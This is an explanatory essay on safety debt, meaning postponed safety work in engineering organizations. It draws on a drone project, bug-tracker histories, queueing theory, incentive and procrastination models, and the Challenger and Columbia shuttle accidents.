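# Safety debt: what happens to safety work that engineering organizations postpone

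## What is safety debt?

Safety debt is safety work that an organization owes but has postponed in favor of other work, together with what it will take to do that work later. A team takes on safety debt when it ships a product before running a test or building a safeguard that it identified as necessary in its own analysis, and it carries the debt until somebody does the work. The idea comes from software engineering, where people have compared unfinished work to borrowed money since the early 1990s.

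In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, a short report on a program for managers of cash investments, Ward Cunningham (1992) wrote that "shipping first time code is like going into debt." His team released early versions and rewrote them as it learned more. A first version may work well and please the customer, but its structure reflects what the programmers understood when they wrote it. Each later change has to work around that structure and takes somewhat longer than it should. Cunningham called the extra time interest and saw the rewrite as repayment. He thought a little debt was useful if the team repaid it promptly, but a team that never did could end up spending all its effort on workarounds. Programmers now use the term technical debt for the extra work that a shortcut taken to deliver software sooner creates later.

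In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, the transcript of a 2009 video, Cunningham complained that bloggers had stretched the debt metaphor. He had meant honest work based on a partial understanding of the problem, and he was "never in favor of writing code poorly" with a plan to fix it later. The broader meaning stuck anyway, and *Managing Technical Debt* (Allman, 2012) also counts unwritten tests, missing documentation and inadequate security as debt.

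Software security had its own version of the term by then. SAFECode's *Practical Security Stories and Security Tasks for Agile Development Environments* (2012), guidance from an industry group, treats "security debt" as an existing term for uncompleted tasks that bear on security. Agile teams work in short cycles called sprints, usually two to four weeks long. They could not finish a long list of security tasks in that time, so they often skipped the list altogether. SAFECode advised teams to avoid the debt where possible, and otherwise to add the unfinished work to the backlog (the list of accepted tasks not yet done) and have business stakeholders approve the remaining risk before release. The security company Veracode now uses the term slightly differently, for known flaws that have stayed unfixed for more than a year.

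*Discovering, Analyzing, and Managing Safety Stories in Agile Projects* (Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser, 2018) defines safety debt as "unfulfilled safety obligations caused by prioritization decisions", meaning decisions that get a working release out quickly "without satisfying its safety requirements". Under this definition, safety debt arises only after somebody has found a hazard and written down what to do about it, and a prioritization decision has left that work undone.

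An accident in the two engineers' own project, a system for flying small drones, shows how safety debt differs from an unforeseen hazard. A new operator took manual control of a drone with the throttle lever in its lowest position, and the drone fell 30 metres to the ground. Nobody had foreseen this, so the team had no safety debt for it before the accident. The debt began afterwards, when the team wrote a requirement that a drone must hover in place during a handover, found no good way to meet it, and settled for training operators to check the lever.

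Other writers define safety debt more broadly. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 studies and identifies 31 types of debt, including some that stay hidden until a system fails. Wallich and Douglas (2026) apply the idea of safety debt to AI companies. The narrow definition is more useful for studying what happens to postponed work, because people can only postpone tasks they know about.

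### The drone example

Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser's system, Dronology, controls drones for emergency work such as searching a river for a missing person. Two related requirements were that the software control up to 50 drones at once and keep them at least three metres apart.

The team met the first requirement early. The second was much harder, and after several rounds of prototypes and redesign, the team was still working on it when the two engineers wrote their paper. In the meantime, the software could fly many drones together but could not be trusted to keep them apart. To continue field tests, the team added a temporary safety requirement that flight routes must not overlap. With that rule, the release could pass the team's end-of-sprint safety check.

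Three quantities describe a debt like this. The *principal* is the work needed to close the gap at the moment it opens, which here means designing, building and testing a reliable way to keep drones apart. Testing is a large part of it, because Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser count a safety requirement as unmet until engineers have properly evaluated the safeguard they built for it. For a later river-rescue demonstration with seven new safety requirements, they planned 42 points of effort for building and 48 for testing.

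*Interest* is the growth of that cost over time. For the demonstration, the team specified a series of narrower measures against collision. Drones would climb to separate altitudes at takeoff, at least four metres apart, and hover there until told to proceed. They would fly home along choreographed paths. The software would warn the user when planned routes overlapped. These measures are sensible, but each adds software that engineers will have to check, and perhaps rewrite, when general collision avoidance arrives. Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser give no figures for this extra work, so how fast the interest grew is unknown. The cost can also fall if a cheaper sensor comes on the market while the team waits.

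*Exposure* is the risk of harm while the gap stays open. The no-overlap rule greatly reduced it but did not remove it. The rule governs planned routes, and one hazard on the team's list is a drone that is not where the software places it because its satellite positioning is wrong. Exposure also builds up with use. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each joint flight has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision. The chance of at least one collision is about 1 in 100 over 100 flights and nearly 1 in 10 over 1,000. Greater use therefore puts more people at risk, even though the code has not changed and the repair may cost no more than before.

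Cunningham's metaphor describes principal and interest well but risk badly. Ordinary technical debt annoys the people who took it on because it slows their work every day. A missing safeguard usually slows nobody, and the release runs just as well without it until there is an accident. Allman points out that a team need not repay a technical debt if the interest will come to less than the repair. That is sound advice about slow algorithms, but a team that applies it to a safety debt and counts only its own working hours will often conclude that it should never add the safeguard. Retiring a system cancels the principal and the interest, but the people who lived near it have already run the risk.

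The people who bear the consequences of safety debt are often not the ones who took it on. In the hazard analysis for Dronology, the victims of a mid-air collision are bystanders on whom the drones fall. They had not agreed to the risk, and had no reason to know that a three-metre requirement existed or that the software did not meet it. The team benefited by starting field tests earlier, though the operators standing in the field shared some of the danger. Allman describes a milder form of this in everyday programming. Developers can usually shift the consequences of a shortcut onto maintainers, support staff or users, and have often moved to another project or company before the problems appear. He thinks this "encourages taking on debt". SAFECode's rule that stakeholders must approve the remaining risk only partly helps, because those stakeholders are on the business side.

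### What becomes of a deferred task

A *deferral* is a decision to do a safety task later. It can end in several ways, most of which look the same from the outside because the safeguard is missing.

| Fate | What happened | What the record needs |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | Somebody did the work and checked it | The closing date and the evidence |
| Rescheduled | The task is still open, with a new date | The old date, the new date and the reason |
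| Replaced by something better | Another measure now serves the same purpose | The new measure, linked to the old task |
| Dropped by decision | Somebody with authority chose not to do it | Who decided, when and why |
| Lapsed | Nobody did it and nobody decided anything | Usually only an old entry, or none |

Dropping and lapsing are both *abandonment*, but they call for different responses. A critic can argue with a recorded decision to drop a task, but a lapse leaves no reasoning to dispute and perhaps nobody who remembers the task.

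The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents and recommends changes to companies and agencies, has kept this kind of record for decades. Its database holds more than 13,000 recommendations issued since 1967. The NTSB's *Status Explanation* lists separate closing codes for a recipient that did what the board asked, one that met the goal another way, one that persuaded the board that the idea was mistaken, and one that refused. Other codes cover recommendations that a newer one has superseded or that no longer apply, for instance because the company went out of business. The closest code to a lapse is the one for recipients that never answered. Each entry has an issue date and, once closed, a closing date. No code records rescheduling, though the board can mark an open recommendation "unacceptable" when it thinks the recipient is moving too slowly.

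Most engineering teams keep their tasks in simpler tools, and the history of Bugzilla, a program for tracking software faults, shows how postponed work lapses. Older versions let a developer resolve a fault as "later" or "remind". Few of these bugs concerned safety, but the mechanism would have been the same for a safety task. Around 2000, in *REMIND and LATER considered harmful to bugzilla.mozilla.org*, a contributor to the Mozilla browser project named Ian asked for both labels to be removed. Bugs with these labels counted as closed, a standard search did not show them, and it was hard to tell when anyone would reopen them. Another participant pointed out that the tracker also stopped treating them as blocking other tasks, so work that still depended on a postponed fix appeared ready to proceed. One count found 353 such bugs. When volunteers wrote to the engineers responsible and got the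 bugs reopened, many proved to be out of date or no longer valid. A fair share of the neglected work therefore deserved to be dropped, but nobody could have known which bugs to drop without checking them.

The Eclipse project, which makes programming tools, had the same two labels, "later" and "remind", and left them in place longer. In August 2009, when it was about to upgrade its tracker, more than 4,000 bugs had one of these labels (Denis, 2009, *Planning Meeting Notes*). According to the notes of a planning meeting (Eclipse, 2009), the upgrade would automatically change every "later" to "won't fix" and every "remind" to "invalid". Developers had ten days to change any bug they wanted handled differently. One team had about 600 of the bugs. Krzysztof Daniel, an IBM engineer whose message appears in Upton's *Bugzilla upgrade* (2009), objected that the people who had marked those bugs "later"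 had probably not meant "never". A colleague noted that some of the owners had since left the project. After reading the new plan, the developer who had offered to sort the team's list wrote "So we don't have to do anything" (Prakash G.R., 2009, *Bugzilla upgrade*).

Somebody decided to change the label on the 4,000 bugs, but no one judged them one by one. After such a conversion, the tracker shows the same "won't fix" for a fault that an engineer weighed and rejected as for one that everybody forgot. Dates help distinguish the two, because a task's current status doesn't show how it got there. A reader who can see that an engineer deferred a fix in 2005, that nobody touched it for four years, and that a script closed it on the same night as thousands of others will recognize a lapse. A task also needs a date when it is first postponed, because one marked "later" with no date can never become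 overdue.

### When deferral is reasonable

Some deferrals are reasonable. A team that refused to release anything before closing every known gap would learn very little from use, and some of the gaps it closed would turn out not to matter. Deferral is reasonable when the team has contained the risk, when the delay will bring information that improves the solution, and when the task has a date on which someone must return to it.

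The drone project has a good example of containment. Firefighters and other users wanted to launch drones from a small boat. Launching was easy, but a drone ordered to return to its launch point would probably land in the water because the boat would have moved. Even if the boat had stayed put, the drone might hit someone in it. The team allowed launches from the boat, set the return point on the river bank, and left boat landings for later. It postponed the dangerous feature along with its safeguard, so the delay left no hazard that could hurt anyone. The no-overlap rule contained less, since the drones did fly together. Training operators to check the throttle lever contained the least, because it works only as long as every operator remembers.

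Cunningham's original reason for borrowing was that developers learn things from software in use that they could not have worked out beforehand. The drone team learned from its field tests in this way, and postponing boat landings gave it time to compare more precise satellite positioning with other ways of guiding a drone home. But a team that already knows how to fix a fault, and postpones the fix because it is busy, learns nothing from the delay.

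Allman wants the return date backed by time set aside in the schedule, a tracked issue, confidence that management will support the work, and knowledge that a good solution exists. Putting off an unsolved problem is a different gamble from putting off a known repair, because the principal, the work needed to fix it, is unknown. The drone team took that gamble when it released joint flight before it knew how to keep the drones apart. The team recorded its debts, but the paper places boat landings "later in the project" and the lasting fix for the throttle problem in "future sprints", and gives no date for either.

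Safety debt needs containment as well as an end date. The University of California, Berkeley knew that its email system, CalMail, was close to capacity. Its chief information officer, Shelton Waggener, chose not to spend a million dollars on an upgrade that the university would use for only 12 months before moving to new technology. The debt had an end date and a sound financial argument, but no containment. In November 2011, during a spike in use, one disk failed, then a second, and the system went down. Allman, who tells the story, does not think the bet was foolish, because the university would probably have saved the million dollars if the system had lasted the year. He also credits Waggener with knowing that he was making a bet and saying so when he lost it.

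## Why does postponed work wait so much longer when a team is busy?

A task that always gives way to urgent work waits for the urgent work already in line and for any that arrives in the meantime. The second wait grows very fast as a team nears full capacity, because the team has fewer moments with nothing more urgent to do. Mathematicians who study waiting lines calculated this effect in the 1950s, and their result applies to any backlog in which safety tasks rank below features.

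### The back of the queue

Alan Cobham, who worked in the US Navy's Operations Evaluation Group, derived the formula in *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems* (1954). One of his examples was a crowded communication channel on which urgent messages go ahead of routine ones. With two classes of work, the average time before anyone starts on a lower-class task is

W₂ = W₀ / ((1 − r₁)(1 − r₁ − r₂))

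Here r₁ is the share of the team's capacity that the upper class (features) takes up, and r₂ is the share that the lower class (safety tasks) takes up. Each share is the number of that class's tasks arriving per day multiplied by the average days per task. W₀ is the average time a new task waits for the team to finish its current one, counting the wait as zero if the team is idle.

Virtamo derives the formula in the lecture notes *Priority queues*. A new feature waits for the current job to finish (W₀) and for the features already in line. If features wait W₁ days on average, the ones in line amount to r₁W₁ days of work. So W₁ = W₀ + r₁W₁, which gives W₁ = W₀ / (1 − r₁). A safety task waits for the current job (W₀), the features in line (r₁W₁), the earlier safety tasks (r₂W₂), and every feature that arrives during its own wait (r₁W₂). Adding these up and solving for W₂ gives Cobham's formula.

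The assumptions are strict. The team works on one task at a time and finishes what it starts. Tasks arrive at random but at a steady average rate. Features always go first, and tasks of the same class go in order of arrival. No task changes class or is dropped before it is done. The total load, r₁ + r₂, must be below 1.

Suppose a team's safety and feature tasks both last one day on average. Task lengths follow an exponential distribution, so most tasks take less than a day and a few take several. However long a task in progress has already taken, it has one more day to run on average, so W₀ in days equals the share of time that the team is busy. Safety work always takes 10% of capacity, and only the amount of feature work changes.

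| Feature work | Total load | Average wait of a feature | Average wait of a safety task | Safety tasks waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 1.8 days | 5.8 days | 0.6 |
| 85% | 95% | 6.3 days | 127 days | 13 |
| 89% | 99% | 9 days | 900 days | 90 |

In the first row a safety task waits 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.3), or about 5.8 days, and in the last row it waits 0.99 / (0.11 × 0.01), or 900 days. Most of the increase comes from dividing by the fraction of time the team is idle, which falls from 0.3 to 0.01. The wait for a feature is calculated without dividing by that fraction.

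Between the second row and the third, the team goes from being busy 95% of the time to 99%. Features take less than three days longer, but safety tasks take more than two years longer. A manager who watches only feature delays would see what looks like an ordinary bad month, and the team itself would notice little because it was already so busy. To see the problem, the manager would have to look at the age of the safety tasks, or count them.

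Changing the order of work only shifts waiting from some tasks to others. Virtamo's notes include a conservation law, due to Leonard Kleinrock, under which the classes' average waits, each weighted by the class's share of capacity, add up to the same total in any order. If the invented team at 99% load took everything in order of arrival, tasks would wait 99 days on average. Putting features first cuts their wait to 9 days but makes safety tasks wait longer. Putting safety first would cut the safety wait to about a day but raise the feature wait to 110 days, which product managers would be unlikely to accept. At 70% load, switching from features first to safety first would cut the safety wait from 5.8 days to 0.8 and delay each feature by less than a day. Putting safety first therefore delays features much less when a team has some slack.

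Above full capacity, the lower-priority class has no stable average wait. Suppose feature work rises to 95% of capacity, for a total load of 105%. Features still get done, after about 20 days, but safety work gets only 5% of capacity when it needs 10%. The team finishes one safety task for every two that arrive, and the backlog grows for as long as the overload lasts. Cobham first thought his formula still gave the right wait for the higher-priority class under overload, but he withdrew that claim in a correction, *Priority Assignment* (1955), after John Danskin pointed out the mistake. The growing backlog in the lower-priority class is not in doubt. *Priority queues with bursty arrivals of incoming tasks* (2008) gives the cut-off for a list on which every task has its own rank. If tasks arrive 5% faster than the team can do them, the team never gets to roughly the lowest-ranked 5%.

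### A few tasks wait far longer than the rest

Waits can be very uneven even within one backlog. *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* (Barabási, 2005) describes a person who keeps a to-do list of fixed length. Each task has a random priority, and at each step the person does the highest-priority task and replaces it with a new one. In simulations, most tasks got done almost at once, but a few stayed on the list for an extremely long time. This happens because the list fills up with low-priority tasks, and nearly every new task outranks them.

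The waits follow a power law, in which the chance of waiting a given number of steps is proportional to one divided by that number. A wait of between 100 and 1,000 steps is then about as likely as a wait of between 10 and 100. If the person instead picks tasks at random or in order of arrival, very long waits are much rarer, because their probability falls exponentially. Two tasks on the list are enough to produce the long waits. The average wait doesn't reveal them. According to *Exact results for the Barabási model of human dynamics*, it is never longer than the number of tasks on the list. With two tasks, the average is at most two steps, although one task may wait for thousands of steps and isn't included in the average until somebody does it.

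Barabási also let the person pick a task at random now and then, as people do. Even a few random picks shorten the longest waits considerably. *Modeling bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, which he wrote with five colleagues, gives a formula for the effect on a list of two tasks. If the person picks at random once in a thousand steps, the power law holds up to waits of about 2,000 steps. If the person does so once in ten steps, waits much longer than 20 steps become rare.

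The evidence for the model came from e-mail, and it has not held up well. In *Log-normal statistics in e-mail communication patterns*, Stouffer, Malmgren and Amaral reanalyzed the same records, which covered 3,188 accounts at a university over 83 days. They rejected the power law. A combination of two bell-shaped curves on a logarithmic scale fitted the reply times much better, with one peak typically around an hour and the other around two days. They also found the model itself implausible. With the settings Barabási used for a list of 100 tasks, someone who sent 100 e-mails a day would need about 300 years to reach the model's steady state, and would then answer almost every new message instantly.

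Only a weaker claim survives, which is that a person can answer most things quickly and a few very late, so the typical case will not reveal the late ones. Letters show the same unevenness over longer periods. Darwin answered about 32% of the letters in his surviving correspondence, Freud 31% and Einstein 24%, and some of the replies took years. *Modeling bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* treats all three men as overloaded queues, in which letters arrived faster than replies went out and the rest were never answered. None of this is evidence about engineering teams, for which recorded closing times of software flaws are a better test.

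### When the backlog makes its own work

Some postponed safety work creates more work while it waits, which neither model includes. For example, a missing check lets a fault through, and somebody has to repair it immediately. Another invented team has 100 hours a week. Routine work takes 80 of them, and 10 hours of new safety work arrive every week. Each 100 hours of safety work in the backlog causes 2 hours of urgent repair a week. The team does repairs first, then routine work, and spends whatever time is left on the safety backlog.

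With a backlog of B hours, repairs take 0.02B hours a week, which leaves 20 − 0.02B hours for safety work. Ten new hours arrive in the meantime, so each week the backlog changes by

10 − (20 − 0.02B) = 0.02B − 10 hours.

This is zero when B is 500. A backlog of 400 hours shrinks by 2 hours in the first week and a little faster each week, and the team clears it in about 81 weeks. A backlog of 600 hours grows by 2 hours in the first week. It reaches about 780 hours after a year and 1,000 after 81 weeks, when repairs take 20 hours a week and leave no time for safety work. From then on, the backlog grows by the full 10 hours a week without limit, and repairs start to take time from routine work too.

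The two teams have the same people, workload and habits, and differ only in how much work they had already postponed. A temporary rush can therefore do permanent harm. Suppose a team is slowly working off a backlog of 300 hours when a product launch takes all the time it would have spent on safety. The backlog grows by 10 hours a week and passes the 500-hour threshold after 20 weeks. If the launch ends after that, the workload returns to its old level but the backlog keeps growing. The threshold is also lower for a busier team. With 85 hours of routine work instead of 80, it falls from 500 hours to 250.

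A backlog's growth is easier to reverse early. When the backlog is 600 hours, anything over 2 extra hours of work a week will start to shrink it. A year later, that takes nearly 6 extra hours a week.

The result depends heavily on the repair rate, and 2 hours a week is high, because every postponed hour then leads to slightly more than an hour of repairs per year. At half an hour a week, the threshold would be 2,000 hours. A backlog of missing safeguards that cause no repairs before an accident has no such threshold, but nothing prompts the team to look at it.

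Organizations can also fall further behind because they get worse at their work as it piles up. In *Disaster Dynamics*, Rudolph and Repenning (2002) built a simulation of this after studying two disasters. At Tenerife airport in 1977, two airliners collided on the runway and 583 people died. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian passenger jet, killing 290 people. In both cases, the crews had faced a stream of small, mostly familiar interruptions, such as garbled radio messages or a jammed gun. In the simulation, unresolved interruptions accumulate and create stress. Some stress makes people work faster, but too much makes them slower and more prone to error, so even more interruptions go unresolved.

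Rudolph and Repenning then simulated a one-minute surge in interruptions. When interruptions arrived at double the normal rate, the organization recovered. At 2.2 times the normal rate, it seemed to cope for several minutes and then collapsed, even though arrivals had returned to normal after the first minute. A higher steady load brought the organization closer to the threshold for collapse, as in the calculation above. More uneven arrivals did not move the threshold, but they made the organization more likely to cross it, even when the average rate stayed the same.

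Rudolph and Repenning's mechanism fits a cockpit crew better than a team with a safety backlog. It relies on the Yerkes–Dodson law, a contested generalization from experiments with mice and electric shocks, which holds that performance rises and then falls as stress increases. They defend the law for problems that people must solve within minutes or hours, and acknowledge that studies of stress over weeks or months often fail to find the pattern. They also leave out interruptions that people can safely ignore for a while, whereas a safety backlog is easy to ignore for months. The figures of 2 and 2.2 come from a simulation, and nobody has measured them in a real crew.

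An earlier model of product development is closer to the problem of safety debt. *Past the Tipping Point* (Repenning, Gonçalves and Black, 2001) draws on more than five years of research at large American manufacturers. It simulates a company that launches one product a year and divides its engineers between finishing this year's product and doing early work on next year's, such as writing down what customers need and checking that the technology is feasible. The product nearest launch gets priority. When the engineers skip early work, design faults appear a year later, and fixing them takes engineers away from early work on the following product.

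If the simulated company completes 60% of its early work in one year, it completes about 75% the next year and nearly all of it the year after. If it completes only 40%, it manages about 25% the next year and eventually stops doing early work. A workload 20% above normal for one year does no lasting damage, but 25% does. Delaying a troubled product doesn't help, because the unfinished work adds to the following year's. These exact thresholds come from the model, but Repenning and colleagues also observed the vicious cycle in real companies, including one where a late, rushed project drew people away from other products.

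### What real teams do differently

None of these models allows for everything a sensible team does when its backlog gets out of hand, such as re-ranking its tasks. *Time-Varying Priority Queuing Models for Human Dynamics* (2011) lists fixed priorities among the key assumptions of Barabási's model and describes alternatives in which a task's priority rises as it ages or as its deadline approaches. Under such a rule, an old safety task eventually reaches the top, as long as the team has enough capacity for all its work. Kleinrock's law still applies, though, so at 99% load the features would have to wait longer. A team that agrees to the rule in a quiet month may abandon it when features start to slip.

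Adding people can shorten the wait by much more than the added capacity suggests. If the first invented team, at 99% load, could do all its work 5% faster, the average wait of a safety task would fall from 900 days to about 103. But help often makes things worse at first. Repenning and colleagues warn that an overloaded team has to spend time training on new tools before they save any, and that this alone can push the team past the tipping point. Rudolph and Repenning add that a larger group has to spend more effort on coordination. In their model, extra people move the threshold further away but don't remove it.

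The other remedy is to take on less work. Cutting feature work from 89% of capacity to 85% shortens the safety wait from 900 days to 127. Cobham advised keeping the share of high-priority work as low as possible, because adding to it delays work of every priority. Rudolph and Repenning describe an aircraft carrier crew that had five planes coming in to land one night, three of them with mechanical trouble. The crew sent the plane with the worst trouble to an airstrip on land, but it ran out of fuel on the way and its two pilots ejected unhurt. The plane had cost at least $38 million, but the others landed safely, and Rudolph and Repenning think that losing it may have prevented something worse.

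Because of these adjustments, the 900 days is not a reliable forecast. The figure also assumes that the team stays at 99% load for many years, and few teams have such a stable workload. A much more reliable conclusion is that small additions to urgent work will lengthen the wait for safety work far more than the wait for features, as long as safety work comes last and the team is nearly full.

In practice, teams under pressure also drop tasks from the bottom of the list. Stouffer and colleagues describe a similar pattern among e-mail users, who commonly reply within the day, within a few days, or never. A safety task facing a 900-day wait will probably lapse before the team reaches it, because its owner will change jobs or somebody will clear out the tracker, as Eclipse did with its 4,000 postponed bugs. The backlog then looks shorter than it would in Cobham's formula, and the average wait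 looks reasonable because it includes only the tasks the team finished.

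## Why do managers keep postponing safety work they believe in?

Cobham's formula gives the wait for safety tasks once a manager has ranked them below features, but it does not explain the ranking. Managers who rank safety last often believe the work matters. They may postpone it because nobody gets credit for preventing a failure, or because employers reward what they can measure. People also give today's effort more weight than next week's, and a run of successes can make a known danger look normal. Much of the postponed work may also have been worth little, and the managers may have been right to put it off.

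### Preventing a failure earns no credit

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) examines why so few companies benefited from improvement methods that worked well when used seriously. It draws on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, chemicals, oil and semiconductors. The title quotes an engineer at a car company.

In Repenning and Sterman's account, output depends on how many hours people spend producing and on capability, their term for how much each hour yields. Maintenance, training and tracing the causes of defects build capability, which erodes without them. When a manager demands more output, people first work longer and then start skipping upkeep. Output rises at once, but the machines take months to deteriorate. Repenning and Sterman call this interval a "grace period".

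Suppose a worker spends 32 hours a week producing 10 units an hour and 8 hours on upkeep, for 320 units a week. If she skips upkeep and spends all 40 hours on production, she makes 400. If her hourly output then falls by 2% a week, she stays ahead of her old weekly total for about 11 weeks, but after half a year she is down to about 237 units a week. Going back to 8 hours of upkeep would at first cut that to about 189, so a manager who is already behind target has a strong reason to keep postponing it. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

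Managers in the trap tend to think that pressuring staff works better than it does. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, a manager puts pressure on the staff, and output rises as if each person were working six more hours a week. Two of those hours come from shorter breaks and less idling, and four from skipped improvement work and training. The manager cannot see what the staff skipped, so he overestimates the effect of his pressure by a factor of three and concludes that they had been slacking. The staff have reason to hide the shortcuts. Engineers at one company called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club". Companies also promote the people who rescue troubled projects, and those people then promote others like themselves.

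The case most relevant to safety debt comes from BP's oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, where a team stopped the plant from burning off butane. The fix took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year. Team members had known about the problem and its solution for eight years but believed they had neither the time nor the resources to act. The fix was part of a wider maintenance program that raised maintenance costs by 30% in its first six months, so a manager judged on half-year results might well have stopped the program. At the chemical company Du Pont, plants that adopted a similar program cut direct maintenance costs by an average of 20%, while costs rose 7% at 23 comparable plants. This comparison overstates the program's effect if the better-run plants were the ones that joined.

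The trap is probably worse for safeguards than for pumps, because somebody notices when a neglected pump eventually breaks down but may not notice when a neglected safeguard stops working. If Repenning and Sterman are right, managers would be likely to postpone safety work most when they expect to change jobs before the consequences appear, and less when they can see what upkeep their staff are skipping.

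### Employers reward what they can measure

Managers may also postpone safety work even when everyone understands the risks. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employees who divide their time between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. For example, a factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces but poorly maintained machines.

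In the model, an hour of one task is as tiring as an hour of any other, and people don't mind working a certain amount. They will therefore work a normal week for a fixed salary and divide their time as the employer asks. A bonus for one task changes this, because the employee then gives up bonus money for every hour spent on anything else.

Suppose an engineer on a fixed salary works 40 hours a week. An hour of feature work is worth $100 to the company. The first 10 hours of safety checks each week are worth $300 each in accidents avoided, but nobody can tell from the results whether she did them. She spends 30 hours on features and 10 on checks, as her manager asks, and produces $6,000 of value. The company then offers her a $20 bonus for every hour's worth of finished features. She now works 45 hours, all of them on features. Feature output rises by half, which looks like a success, but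 the value of her work falls to $4,500 and the company owes her a $900 bonus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if one of a worker's two tasks is important but cannot be measured at all, the best contract is a fixed salary with no bonus, even when the employer can measure the other task well. They also find that an employer with two workers should give the easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other. For a software company, that would mean separate safety engineers whose pay does not depend on releases.

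The engineer drops safety completely only because the model assumes she has no preference between tasks. An engineer who hates shipping unsafe products would give up fewer hours of checks. If doing the checks also made feature work easier, a bonus for features could increase both. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence about contracts, not accidents. For instance, electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople instead of using independent representatives where individual sales were hard to measure. A direct test would check whether safety work falls when a company introduces release bonuses and recovers when it withdraws them. If the model is right, better information about the risks should make little difference, whereas in Repenning and Sterman's account it should help a great deal.

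### Always next week

A manager may keep postponing a safety task even when she would benefit from it herself. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) note that in February, almost anyone would choose seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 over eight hours on April 15. When April 1 comes, most people would put the work off until April 15. O'Donoghue and Rabin call this tendency present bias, and model it by multiplying all future costs and benefits by a number β less than 1, while counting today's in full.

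Suppose an automated safety test takes 40 hours to build and then saves an hour of manual checks on each of the next 1,000 working days. To a manager with a β of 0.8, building it today feels like 40 hours of work, but building it tomorrow feels like only 32. Waiting a day therefore seems to save 8 hours, while losing that day's benefit feels like losing only 0.8 hours. She sincerely plans to build the test tomorrow, but the next day she makes the same calculation and puts it off again. She never builds it, although on any of the first 900 days she would much rather build it that day than never.

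She wrongly believes that she will be less biased tomorrow. O'Donoghue and Rabin call her "naive". A "sophisticated" person has the same bias but knows it. She would accept a delay of up to 10 days, since 10 days of benefits feel like 8 hours, but she builds the test within that time because she knows she can't count on herself to do it later.

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, give the general condition. A completely naive person delays a task forever if

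v/c < (1 − βδ)/(βδ)

Here c is the effort the task takes, v is the benefit in each later period, and δ is the ordinary discount factor for one period. With a β of 0.8 and a δ close to 1, the right-hand side is about 0.25, so the manager will start only if the test would make up for the effort of building it within about four days. The condition compares that effort with a single day's benefit, so the test is no more likely to get built if it would save time for decades.

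Having a better option can lead people to do nothing. Suppose the manager could instead spend an hour writing a checklist that saves half an hour a day. If that were her only choice, she would do it immediately. But the automated test is better in the long run, so she plans to build that and ends up with neither. In the model, she can do only one of the two, whereas a real team could write the checklist first, much as the drone team started with its no-overlap rule. O'Donoghue and Rabin also show that people may procrastinate more over important goals than unimportant ones, because important goals lead them to plan more ambitious work.

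Whether the manager postpones the work also depends on how often she can reconsider. If her team could start such projects only on the first working day of each month, she would lose about 20 days of benefits by waiting. That loss would feel like 16 hours to her, twice what she would save by waiting, so she would start at once.

O'Donoghue and Rabin acknowledge that outside deadlines and learning from past failures keep people from delaying forever. Their model also describes one person, while a manager's colleagues may remind her of her promise or share her optimism. Present bias would appear in a task tracker as the same task repeatedly postponed for a short time while its estimated effort and benefit stay the same.

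### Getting away with it

Managers can also stop seeing a danger as a danger. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its seven crew members, because rubber seals called O-rings failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. After a long study of the records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA had gradually come to accept damage to the seals as normal, a process she called the normalization of deviance. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) rejects the usual account, in which managers under schedule pressure knowingly overrode engineers who objected to the launch.

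*System Effects*, a later chapter by Vaughan, describes how this happened. A flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. Some damage exceeded what they had considered acceptable, but the circumstances were so unusual that they did not expect it again. Eventually damage became so common that they took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. NASA stopped flights for obvious threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but put off a thorough analysis of ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Senior reviewers relied on the project engineers' own analysis, so they approved the same conclusion each time.

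The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before *Challenger*, which is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would still happen nearly 4 times in 10. If the chance were 1 in 100, they would happen nearly 8 times in 10. The record therefore only about doubled the odds that the risk was 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 25.

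In 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, after a piece of insulating foam struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) reports that foam had come off the same part of the fuel tank on 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence. The board concluded that NASA had normalized this problem too. This supports Vaughan's theory, but not independently, because she worked on the board's staff and the board compared its findings with her earlier research.

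The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a more general drift towards accidents in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictures workers moving about in a space bounded by financial failure, unbearable workload and unsafe work. They constantly try small variations in how they work. Managers push them away from financial failure, and workers prefer less effort, so over time the variations carry them towards the boundary of unsafe work.

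Extra layers of protection can hide the drift. When one safeguard lapses, the others still work and nothing visible happens. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. People responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers and timetable had each made local decisions to save time or money, and none of them could see how the decisions combined. Rasmussen expected people to use up any extra safety margin by working closer to the new limit, and thought safety campaigns would help only while they continued. He preferred to show workers where the limit was and let them practise near it.

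Rasmussen based his account largely on accidents. Organizations that drifted and then corrected themselves do not appear in accident reports, so his evidence can't show how often drift ends in disaster. His account does explain how a safety margin can disappear without anyone deciding to give it up.

### When postponing was right

Many postponed tasks should wait or never be done, as with Mozilla's obsolete bugs, but all of these accounts start from work that somebody should have done. Every shuttle mission produced anomalies in many parts, and the O-rings are easier to pick out after the accident than they were before it. Kyle Hyndman, of the University of Texas at Dallas, notes that delay can be the best strategy when a task gets easier or harder over time and a person is waiting for a good moment to do it.

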